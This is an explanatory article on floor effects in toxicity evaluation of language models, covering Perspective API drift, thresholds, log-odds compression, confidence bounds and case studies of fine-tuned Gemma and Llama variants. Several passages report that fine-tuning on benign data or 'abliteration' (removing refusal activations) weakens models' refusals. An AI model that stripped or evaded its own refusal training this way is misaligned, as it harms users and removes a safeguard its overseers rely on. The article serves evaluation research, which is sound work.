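# Floor effects in toxicity measurement: detecting small changes when harmful outputs are rare

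## What a toxicity rate is and why it is now often near zero

A toxicity rate is the share of a language model's outputs, on a specified set of prompts, that a specified scorer counts as toxic or otherwise harmful. The scorer may be a classifier, a second language model, or a person. Researchers use the rate to compare models and to check whether a change to a model, such as new training data or a filter, made its outputs more or less harmful. The baseline is the rate before the change, or the rate of the model used for comparison. Many current models have a baseline close to zero on the standard tests, so the rate can't fall much further. Statisticians call this a floor effect, which occurs when scores are so close to their lowest possible value that real differences are hard to detect.

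Much of this work takes its idea of toxicity from the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. The service scores text between 0 and 1 for toxicity, with separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition concerns manners in conversation, so it doesn't cover polite instructions for making a poison.

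### From prompts to a percentage

To measure a toxicity rate, an evaluator chooses prompts, samples responses, scores each one, applies a threshold and takes an average. The choices made at each step can change the result even when the model stays the same.

The choice of prompts probably affects the toxicity rate most. Much later work reuses the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four equal bands of Perspective score. It cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for the model to continue. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the set contains far more of them than ordinary text does, and a rate over the whole set doesn't describe any natural stream of text. Researchers therefore usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. For Meta's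 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) found a rate of 2.58% on non-toxic prompts and 62.79% on toxic ones. An even mixture would give about 33%.

Next the model writes its responses. Each is sampled at random, so the evaluator has to decide how many to sample, how long they can be and where they stop. The stopping point alone can affect the toxicity score. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a long prompt full of sample conversations with a polite assistant made models less toxic. When a model continued past its answer, it also wrote the human's reply, typically a cheerful thank-you. The researchers had to block this extra text because it lowered the average toxicity score by more than the polite prompt did.

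Toxicity scores depend on both the scorer and the date of scoring. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the sentences from RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The dataset had been built so that half of its sentences scored above 0.5 in 2020. Only a quarter did in 2023, because Jigsaw had retrained the model behind Perspective. The score for a harmless fragment about arthropods being invertebrate animals fell from 0.84 to 0.11.

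The threshold then turns each score into a label of toxic or not toxic. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, while others prefer 0.7. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) criticizes researchers for often leaving the threshold out of their papers. Of the rescored sentences, 25% reach 0.5 but only 5% reach 0.75. The toxicity rate for the same sentences is therefore 50%, 25% or 5%, depending on the year of scoring and the threshold.

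Averaging can also distort the rate. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, took five continuations per prompt. Pozzobon and colleagues found that it counted identical toxic continuations only once but still divided by five, and that its default sampling settings made identical continuations likely for some models. A model that produced the same toxic continuation five times would score 20% on that prompt instead of 100%.

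### Mean score, share over a threshold, failure rate

Published toxicity figures may refer to any of three different quantities, and it is easy to take one for another.

The mean toxicity score is the average of the raw scores, with no threshold. Askell and colleagues preferred it because it changed smoothly as models grew, while metrics that used a maximum or a threshold varied erratically. The mean can hide rare bad outputs. Suppose one model scores 0.05 on every output, and another scores 0 on 95% of outputs and 1 on the other 5%. Both have a mean of 0.05, but the share of outputs scoring over 0.5 is 0% for the first model and 5% for the second. Harmless text also tends to receive a small positive score, so in practice the lowest mean is somewhat above zero.

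The failure rate on harmful requests is a different kind of measurement. The prompts ask for clearly harmful help, such as with building a bomb, and a scorer decides whether the response gave it. Some developers, including Anthropic, publish the complement, the harmless response rate, which is the share of these requests that the model refuses or answers safely. Perspective is a poor scorer here because it would give a low toxicity score to a polite, well-organised answer that helped someone build a bomb, and might give a high score to a refusal that quoted the user's insults.

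Evaluators sometimes combine the two. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports the mean Perspective score of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's refusals. A low mean shows that the wording stayed civil, but it doesn't measure whether the model complied.

### RealToxicityPrompts and the worst of 25

In 2020 the models being tested were mostly plain text predictors, and researchers wanted to know how easily they produced abusive text. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each prompt and computed two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51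 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones. The other four models in the study, including GPT-3, had toxicity probabilities between 0.44 and 0.60 on non-toxic prompts.

A model can be reported as toxic on half of all innocuous prompts largely because a prompt counts as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is. If each continuation has the same chance *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^25, which is 22% when *p* is 1% and 2.5% when *p* is 0.1%. The expected maximum is raised for a similar reason. If 24 continuations score 0.02 and one scores 0.2, the prompt counts as 0.2. Taking the worst of 25 therefore keeps a score clearly above zero even when the rate for single responses is close to zero.

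Sampling 25 continuations per prompt requires 25 times as many outputs as sampling one, and the toxicity probability counts only whether a prompt produced any toxic continuation, not how many. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 25,000 continuations, of which 250, or 1%, are toxic. The toxicity probability is 25% if those 250 come from 250 different prompts, but 1% if they all come from the same ten.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 measurement with a single continuation per prompt. On prompts they describe as non-toxic, 4.2% of outputs scored above the 0.5 threshold. This roughly agrees with the older toxicity probability of 0.48, which by the formula above implies about 2.6% per continuation if all prompts are equally risky, and more if the risk varies, as it surely does. The comparison is loose because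 Jigsaw had changed Perspective in between and the paper does not give the number of prompts. Still, about one toxic output in 24 is a reasonable estimate for an untuned model completing ordinary web text.

The same authors then added DExperts, a method that steers each word choice with two helper models, one tuned on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic comments. The share over the threshold fell to 0.0%, so even a better method could not have scored better on that test.

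### The Perspective API as an instrument

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models. Perspective's faults therefore affect much of the published research, and some are directly relevant to measuring low toxicity rates.

One problem is that researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues respond that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If so, a text that scores 0.5 is as likely to be toxic as harmless only when the two kinds of text are equally common. When only one in a hundred of a model's outputs is toxic, an output with that score is much less likely to be toxic.

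Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from the published documentation. This was enough for 20-token continuations, but current chat models often write several paragraphs, and anything toxic in the later ones would not affect the score.

Jigsaw also retrains its toxicity classifier without announcing it, which changes the scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, a few months after its paper had passed review. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on identical text. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with the published UDDIA figure would have credited the new method with an improvement caused by the retraining.

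Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February and will not offer direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive as a reference for old texts, but they cannot use it to score a new model's outputs.

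Some evaluators have already moved to other scorers. *TriEval* (2026), a pipeline for testing bias, toxicity and truthfulness, uses a language model as judge, partly because Perspective can change between versions. A judge model has the same problem unless the evaluator fixes and publishes its version and instructions. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. Researchers who want to connect old rates with new ones have until the end of December to score the same outputs with both Perspective and its replacement.

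### Why the rates fell

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, and it tends to continue a sentence in the tone it began in. Most developers then add instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers, and refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The model is then more likely to treat a half-sentence as a request for help, and it replies in the even tone of its training examples. Refusals are also polite, so they lower both the Perspective score and the failure rate.

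Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by running base models and their instruction-tuned versions on the same prompts, with Perspective as the scorer.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 20.33% | 98.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.22 | 2.58% | 62.79% |
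| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 21.67% | 99.50% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.19 | 4.67% | 79.26% |

Tuning brought the rates on non-toxic prompts close to the floor, but the rates on toxic prompts stayed far above it. The two metrics also rank the tuned models differently, since Mistral's has the lower expected maximum toxicity but the higher toxicity probability.

The paper describes the toxicity probability in the table as an average score, but on toxic prompts it exceeds the expected maximum (98.75% against 0.84 for the base Llama). An average cannot exceed the expected maximum of the same scores. The percentages for non-toxic prompts are multiples of 1/1,200 for all seven models in the study, so they are almost certainly shares of 1,200 prompts, with 244 prompts for the base Llama and 31 for the tuned one. The comparison also does not separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of refusal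 training, because it uses each tuned model as its developer released it.

Part of the fall in published rates has nothing to do with either kind of training. Retraining Perspective lowered many scores by itself. Some developers, including Google, have also used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. Hartmann and colleagues object that such a model will score well when the same tool grades it, because the filter and the test miss the same toxic text.

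The drop in Llama's toxicity rate after tuning can be expressed in percentage points, as the difference between the two rates, or in relative terms, as that difference divided by the baseline rate. On non-toxic prompts, the rate fell by 17.75 percentage points, or 87% in relative terms. On toxic prompts, it fell by 36 points, about twice as much, but by only 36% in relative terms. Whether tuning helped more on toxic or non-toxic prompts therefore depends on the measure.

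Each rate is also an estimate from a limited sample. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. For 31 toxic results in 1,200, the 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 3.6%. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. With two independent samples of 1,200 prompts and the usual 5% significance level, a test would almost certainly detect a halving of the base model's 20.33% rate, but it would detect a halving of the tuned model's 2.58% rate only a little more than 60% of the time.

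## How a near-zero baseline hides the effect of an intervention

Larger samples make small changes in a toxicity rate easier to detect, but they may not help if the prompts almost never lead any model to produce harm. With such prompts, a developer can change a model a great deal and the measured rate will hardly change.

### A test too hard for its takers

The idea of a floor effect comes from psychological testing, where a test that is too hard for the people taking it cannot rank them. Most IQ tests report no score below 40. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (Sansone, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier study of 217 children with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. On the arithmetic part of the test, 94% of the males received the lowest possible score, even though they surely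 differed in how well they could do arithmetic.

Part of the loss came from how the test converts raw points into standard scores. Sansone and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old who earns 10 points on a reasoning task. Children of that age average 24.31 points, with a standard deviation of 3.37, so this child is 4.25 standard deviations below average. The test cannot report a score lower than three standard deviations below average, so a child with a few more points would receive the same score. Sansone and colleagues instead expressed each raw score as a distance from the average, with no lower limit. The new scores predicted separate measures, such as ratings of everyday skills, better than the official ones did, which is good evidence that the recovered differences were real.

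A floor effect is a particular problem when researchers want to measure change. *Executive Function in Fragile X Syndrome*, a systematic review, points out that many different low raw scores convert to the same lowest standard score, so a child can improve during a treatment and still get the same standard score.

A prompt that almost no model answers harmfully is like a test question that almost no child can answer, because it gives nearly every model the same result. A thousand such prompts cannot rank two models, even if one of them would turn abusive much sooner on other prompts. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* applies a rule of thumb that some medical researchers use, which counts a floor effect as present when more than 15% of patients report the lowest possible score. At a toxicity rate of 0.5%, 99.5% of outputs have the lowest possible score. The comparison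 is rough, since a questionnaire score has many levels and an output's label has only two.

The analogy is also limited because a harmless output contains no harm and has no hidden value below that. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor*, distinguish a lowest score that hides lower values from a true zero, such as no alcohol in the past week. Their statistical remedy, Tobit modeling, treats each lowest score as a stand-in for an unknown lower value. That makes sense for the children in the fragile X study but less sense for harmless outputs. Measurement can still miss the model's tendency to produce harm, which is a property of the model over many prompts and samples.

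### Why a rate may not move

When a developer changes a model and its toxicity rate stays the same, the change may have had no effect. It's also possible that the rate was already too close to zero to fall much further, that the sample was too small to show a difference, or that the prompts or scorer were not sensitive to what changed.

An intervention can lower a harmful output rate of 0.5% by at most half a percentage point. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, a perfect intervention would reduce the number of harmful outputs from about five to zero. That difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, because if two equally harmful models produced five harmful outputs between them, all five would come from the same model about one time in 16. A drop from six to zero is significant, since the corresponding probability is about one in 32. So when two samples of equal size are compared, even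 a perfect intervention cannot produce a significant result if the baseline sample contains fewer than six harmful outputs. Harder prompts raise the baseline, which makes a larger reduction possible and easier to detect.

A sample that is too small can hide a change at any baseline. With 50 outputs from each model, an evaluator would usually miss a fall in the rate of toxic outputs from 50% to 40%, even though the rate is far from zero. Near zero, the small sample and the lack of room to fall overlap as causes, because a large enough sample would reveal even a fall from 0.5% to 0.3%.

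An unresponsive test is a different problem, because sampling more outputs only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong thing. For example, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions and answers from Databricks, after removing anything related to safety. They then gave the model 440 harmful requests. After four passes through the data, it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of them, depending on the random seed used in training, a substantial increase on the original model. For the hate-speech requests, the researchers also scored the fulfilled responses with Perspective, and their mean toxicity changed much less than the fulfilment rate.

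Judged by mean toxicity alone, fine-tuning appeared to do little, partly because some of the new responses were civil. Asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at dinner, the fine-tuned Llama produced a bland remark about the economy. The judge model counted this as fulfilling the request, and Perspective gave it a score of 0.040. Another reason is that Fraser and colleagues scored only the responses that fulfilled a request, so the mean could stay the same while the number of such responses grew. A toxicity rate over all responses would probably have risen.

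Evaluators can often tell these causes apart. If the confidence interval for the difference between the two rates is narrow enough to exclude every effect that matters, the sample is large enough. To check the prompts and the scorer, they can run the test on a model known to behave worse in the relevant way. If that model's rate is no higher, the problem is in the prompts or the scorer.

### The same shift at different baselines

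Even when the test does respond, an intervention of a given strength changes a low toxicity rate less than it changes one near the middle of the range. Statisticians often describe the strength of an effect in log-odds. The odds of a harmful output are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the toxicity rate, and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate has to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so another shift of the same size is always possible.

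Suppose an intervention lowers the log-odds of a harmful output by 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.61. If the baseline rate is 50%, the odds fall from 1 to 0.61 and the rate falls to 37.8%. If the baseline rate is 0.5%, the odds fall from 0.00503 to 0.00305 and the rate falls to 0.30%.

| Starting rate | Rate after a fall of 0.5 in log-odds | Change in points | Rate after a rise of 0.5 in log-odds | Change in points |
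|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.8% | −12.2 | 62.2% | +12.2 |
| 20% | 13.2% | −6.8 | 29.2% | +9.2 |
| 5% | 3.1% | −1.9 | 8.0% | +3.0 |
| 0.5% | 0.30% | −0.20 | 0.82% | +0.32 |

*Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson, 2019) bases its formal definition of floor and ceiling effects on this kind of compression. Let *x* be the current level on a bounded scale, *f* a function such as the logit that stretches the scale, and *s* a fixed shift on the stretched scale. The new level is *f*⁻¹(*f*(*x*) + *s*). Near a floor or ceiling, the difference between the new level and *x* shrinks towards zero although *s* stays the same.

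The researchers simulated experiments with this property and found that floors hid real effects. In designs with two factors, the standard *F*-test also reported interactions that did not exist. The table suggests how such false interactions can arise with toxicity rates. If a filter lowers the log-odds by 0.5 both in a model with a 20% toxicity rate and in one with a 0.5% rate, the toxicity rate falls by 6.8 percentage points in the first and 0.2 in the second. An analyst could mistake this difference for evidence that the filter suits the first model much better.

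As the baseline rate nears zero, the effect and the sampling noise both shrink, but the effect shrinks faster. With 2,400 outputs from each model, a fall from 50% to 37.8% is about 8.6 times the standard error of the difference. A fall from 0.5% to 0.30% is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so a significance test would usually not distinguish it from chance.

By contrast, a change of a fixed number of percentage points is easier to detect when the baseline is near zero. With the same 2,400 outputs, a rise from 50% to 51% is 0.7 standard errors, while a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% is about 3.5. A near-zero baseline therefore makes it easier to detect that a model has become clearly worse, but it hides improvements and small proportional changes in either direction.

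### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Because of this compression, the choice of effect measure matters. An evaluator can report the absolute difference in percentage points, the ratio of the new rate to the old one, or the odds ratio, which is the new odds divided by the old odds. In the example above, the ratio is 0.76 for the fall from 50% and 0.61 for the fall from 0.5%, while the odds ratio is 0.61 for both. When the rate *p* is near zero, the ratio and the odds ratio are almost equal because 1 − *p*, the denominator of the odds, is close to 1.

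The choice of scale matters more when the baselines are far apart. In Zhang and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, tuning had a larger effect on one set of prompts in percentage points and on the other in relative terms. In log-odds, the fall is larger on the toxic prompts, at 3.8 against 2.3 on the others. This is partly because the base model's rate on toxic prompts was 98.75%, and near 100% a small change in percentage points is a large change in log-odds.

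The absolute difference is probably the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to deploy a model. A fall from 0.5% to 0.3% means 2,000 fewer harmful outputs per million if the test prompts resemble what users will type. Adversarial prompts don't, so a difference measured on them is a poor guide to the number of harms in use. The ratio is more likely to carry over to other prompts, though it may not.

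Relative changes also depend on which outcome the developer reports. If the harmful response rate falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, that is a 40% decrease, but the harmless response rate rises from 99.5% to 99.7%, a relative increase of 0.2%. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting harmless responses instead of harmful ones only replaces it with its reciprocal.

Relative measures don't work well when a count is zero. If harmful outputs fall from three in 1,000 to none in 1,000, the absolute difference is 0.3 percentage points, but the ratio is 0, an apparent 100% reduction, and the log-odds of the new rate is minus infinity. If the order is reversed, the ratio requires division by zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to every count, harmful and harmless, before computing the odds ratio. In this example, that gives an odds ratio of 0.14, while adding 1 gives 0.25, so the apparent reduction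 in the odds is 86% or 75% depending on an arbitrary constant. Neither figure is very reliable, because a difference of three against none could easily be due to chance.

A toxicity rate of zero can also come from a model that no longer produces coherent text. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) tested edits to a model's internals at several strengths. In one configuration the toxicity metrics reached zero but the outputs became incoherent, and the paper rightly does not count this as an improvement in safety. Its best result was a drop of 14.8 points with a modest loss of fluency. A developer who ranked the settings by percentage reduction alone would have chosen the incoherent configuration.

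### What fine-tuning did to Gemma

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) shows most of these problems in real data. The models are small and old by now, so the rates are of historical interest, but the design is still common. The researchers compared 28 models: base models from Google, Meta and Microsoft where available, the developers' instruction-tuned versions, versions the researchers fine-tuned further on Dolly, and popular variants others had uploaded to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

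Each model received the same 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 came from the part of that dataset with a "severe toxicity" score above 0.75, and 400 came from a different benchmark, with 100 each on race, gender, age and religion. Models wrote up to 50 tokens at temperature 0, so they always chose the most likely next token. Each prompt therefore had one fixed answer from each model, and a larger sample would have required more prompts.

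Hawkins and colleagues scored each output from 0 to 1 with a hate-speech classifier and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic. In *LFTW R4 Target*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues attribute the classifier to their work on detecting online hate. It is meant to detect abuse of groups defined by characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or gender, which is narrower than Perspective's definition of toxicity.

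Google's Gemma-2-2B had the most striking results. The counts below are calculated from the paper's rates for each group of prompts.

| Version of Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity rate | Toxic outputs in 2,400 | Of these, from the 1,000 severe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6% | 158 | 104 |
| Instruction-tuned by Google | 0.6% | 15 | 11 |
| Then fine-tuned on Dolly | 6.0% | 144 | 100 |
| "Abliterated" to refuse less | 0.8% | 18 | 12 |
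| EZO-Common-T2, a community variant | 0.4% | 9 | 7 |

Instruction tuning removed nine-tenths of the toxic outputs, leaving 15, but a single training pass through a harmless dataset raised the count to 144, almost its original level. This increase is clear without a statistical test. The floor did not hide it because a rate of 0.6% can rise a long way.

Results for the other models suggest that the starting point mattered a good deal. The six instruction-tuned models had rates between 0.6% and 6.3% before training on Dolly, and between 5.8% and 8.8% afterward. The two Gemma models started lowest and rose most, while Llama-2-7B started highest and fell slightly, from 6.3% to 5.8%. Hawkins and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A model may forget its safety training, in which case its rate should drift back to that of its own base model, or it may pick up the style of the new data,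 in which case all models should end at a similar rate. The figures fit the second explanation somewhat better, because the older Gemma-2B reached 8.8%, well above its base model's 5.0%, and forgetting alone would not explain that.

### The variant that refused less

The result for the abliterated version is harder to interpret. Abliteration usually means finding and removing the pattern in a model's internal activations that is associated with refusal, though Hawkins and colleagues describe it as a kind of fine-tuning. One would expect a model that refuses less to be more harmful. The rate rose from 0.6% to 0.8%, or from 15 toxic outputs to 18. The relative increase is a third when calculated from the rounded rates, but a fifth when calculated from the counts.

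Toxicity had little room to fall, but that cannot explain this result, because the expected change was an increase. With the Dolly version, the same prompts and scorer had already registered a large increase in the same model.

The sample partly explains this result. If the two sets of outputs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.6 points. The abliterated version's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.4 times the original's. This rules out an effect anywhere near the size of Dolly's, but not a doubling, which would matter to someone running the model at scale.

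The most plausible explanation for the small increase is that the test does not measure what abliteration changes. Most of the prompts are half-sentences that do not ask for anything, so a model has little reason to refuse them. The scorer, like Perspective, would miss polite help with a crime. The result also suggests that Gemma's low rate on these prompts came mainly from its even tone, which it kept after abliteration, and much less from refusals.

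Some evidence counts against this reading. An "uncensored" variant of Llama-2-7B had a rate of 10.0% on the same prompts, compared with 6.3% for Meta's chat version, so the test does respond to some attempts to remove refusals. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the makers of the two variants may have used different data. Training on new conversations can change a model's tone as well as its willingness to answer, as Dolly seems to have done, but removing only the refusals may leave the tone unchanged. The abliteration of Gemma also may not have worked very well. The study did not count how many openly harmful requests each version fulfilled, which would have settled the question.

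### Two Llama variants and the severe prompts

The researchers also compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two variants that other developers had tuned for German and Chinese. Over all 2,400 prompts, the toxicity rate was 4.1% for the original, 4.0% for the German SauerkrautLM and 5.5% for Chinese-Chat. Hawkins and colleagues found no credible difference between the original and either variant, because the interval for each difference included zero. They did find credible differences on the 1,000 severe prompts, where SauerkrautLM was less toxic than the original (5.7% compared with 7.2%) and Chinese-Chat was more toxic (10.2%).

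Harder prompts leave more room for models to differ. On the random prompts, all three rates were between 1.0% and 1.8%, so including these prompts in the total dilutes any difference on the severe ones. The total can also hide changes in opposite directions. SauerkrautLM had 15 fewer toxic outputs than the original on the severe prompts (57 against 72) but 12 more on the rest (39 against 27), so its total was only three lower.

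Comparing the counts, however, leads to different conclusions from the study's in two places. Chinese-Chat produced 133 toxic outputs over all prompts, and the original model produced 99. That difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level, but the study found no credible difference. For SauerkrautLM on the severe prompts, the difference between 57 and 72 is only about 1.4 standard errors, but the study did find a credible difference. Both calculations treat the outputs as independent, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison might change them somewhat. But the conclusions probably differ mainly because Hawkins and colleagues compared the raw scores instead of the counts.

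### Whether raw scores avoid the floor

Analysing raw toxicity scores seems like a natural way around the floor, because applying a threshold discards information. A threshold of 0.5, for example, treats scores of 0.01 and 0.49 as the same. Hawkins and colleagues gave this loss of information as one reason for analysing the scores directly. *SGM* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, reports an average Perspective score alongside its harmful rate.

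Most of the raw scores are near the floor too. When Surana and colleagues plotted the scores of GPT-2's outputs, the majority clustered near zero, with a long thin tail reaching past 0.5. The tail is even thinner for a model with fewer toxic outputs. An average over such scores depends heavily on the harmless outputs. Suppose 0.6% of outputs score 0.9 and the rest average 0.010. The mean is 0.0153. If an intervention halves the toxic share, the mean falls to 0.0127. But if the intervention also changes the model's style so that harmless outputs average 0.0127 instead of 0.010, the mean returns to about 0.0153, even though half of the toxic outputs are gone.

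The statistical model in the Hawkins study gives the toxic outputs even less influence than an average would. The researchers used BEST, which Kruschke (2013) proposed in *Bayesian Estimation Supersedes the t Test* as a replacement for the *t*-test. BEST assumes that the scores follow a *t*-distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal distribution. The thicker tails reduce the influence of outliers, as the statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2013) explains. According to RDocumentation, BEST estimates the thickness of the tails from the data, so it can discount extreme values more when a sample has many of them.

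This is sensible when an outlier is likely to be a mistake, such as a typing error in a table of heights. In a toxicity test the outliers are the toxic outputs. The discount follows from the formula for the distribution. In estimating the centre *μ*, the model in effect gives each score *y* a weight of

(*ν* + 1) / (*ν* + ((*y* − *μ*)/*σ*)²),

where *σ* is the typical spread of the scores and a lower *ν* means thicker tails. Take *μ* = 0.01, *σ* = 0.01 and *ν* = 2 as an illustration. A harmless output that scores 0.02 has a weight of 1, and a toxic output that scores 0.90 has a weight of about 0.0004. How hard each pulls on the estimate is its weight times its distance from the centre, and on that measure the harmless output pulls about 30 times as hard as the toxic one. In an ordinary average the toxic output would pull 89 times as hard as the harmless one.

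With scores like these, BEST mostly compares one model's typical harmless output with another's. That could explain both disagreements with the counts. Chinese-Chat could produce a third more toxic outputs without shifting the centre of its scores, and SauerkrautLM could have a lower centre on the severe prompts without a clear fall in toxic outputs. The strength of this effect depends on the values BEST fitted in each comparison. Hawkins and colleagues chose a Bayesian analysis partly because large samples can make trivial differences statistically significant, but their method can have a similar problem when harmless scores cluster tightly.

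Evaluators can also transform the scores first. In simulations by Šimkovic and colleagues, most methods did better after a log or logit transformation that suited the shape of the data, but a *t*-test that trims extreme values did badly. On a logit scale, however, the step from 0.001 to 0.002 is as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.67. Transforming toxicity scores this way therefore gives great weight to differences between texts that no reader would call toxic.

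Raw points helped with the IQ tests because each point represented a correct answer and Sansone and colleagues checked the recovered scores against other measures. A toxicity classifier's low scores may not be as reliable. An evaluator could test them by asking people to compare outputs that score 0.05 with outputs that score 0.20. If people reliably judge the higher-scoring outputs to be worse, lowering the threshold would raise the count and make smaller changes detectable. Otherwise, the extra counts would only add noise.

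## What zero or a few harmful outputs prove about one model

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 outputs from a model and the scorer flags none of them. The measured toxicity rate is 0%, but the true rate across all possible outputs to prompts of this kind may well be higher. A model with a true rate of 1% would produce no harmful outputs in 37% of such tests. The evaluator therefore needs to report a clean result with an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence level.

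The usual textbook interval can't supply one. The Wald interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the measured rate and *n* the number of outputs. When *p̂* is 0 the square root is 0 too, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 100 outputs had proved that the model never produces harm. The formula estimates sampling noise from the variation in the sample, and 100 harmless labels have no variation. The bootstrap, which estimates noise by resampling the data many times, fails in the same way because resampling 100 zeros only gives more zeros.

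The Wald interval can be unreliable even with a large sample, because it requires a reasonable number of harmful outputs. If the true rate is 0.05%, 30% of tests with 2,400 outputs would find no harmful ones, giving an interval of zero width.

### The rule of three

A better bound starts from the probability of a clean result. If the outputs are independent and each is harmful with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* outputs is harmful is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it has fallen to 5%:

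(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 100 clean outputs, the rule gives 3%, and the exact solution is 2.95%.

The bound depends only on *n*, the number of prompts, so a reported rate of 0% means little without it. For example, Surana and colleagues reported a rate of 0.0% for GPT-2 with DExperts, but readers need *n* to work out which true rates that result rules out.

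The 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 4.74/*n* after one harmful output in a sample of *n*, 6.30/*n* after two and 7.75/*n* after three. In a sample of 1,000, the bounds for zero to three harmful outputs are 0.30%, 0.47%, 0.63% and 0.77%.

These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so when there are no harmful outputs, its upper limit solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/*n*, or 3.62% for 100 outputs. Evaluators should choose between the two before they see the count, using the one-sided bound to claim that the rate is no higher than some value and the two-sided interval to estimate the rate. An evaluator who would have reported a two-sided interval after one harmful output, but switches to the one-sided bound after none, makes the result look better than it is.

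### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys

Three other intervals work for any count, including zero.

The Wilson interval keeps the bell-curve approximation but computes the noise at each candidate rate *p* instead of at *p̂*. It contains every *p* for which the measured rate lies within *z* standard errors, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The limits solve (*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which gives

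[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With no harmful outputs, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. After *k* harmful outputs, its upper limit is the harmful-output rate that would produce *k* or fewer in only 2.5% of samples, and its lower limit is the rate that would produce *k* or more in only 2.5% of samples. Whatever the true rate is, the interval contains it in at least 95% of tests, and usually in more.

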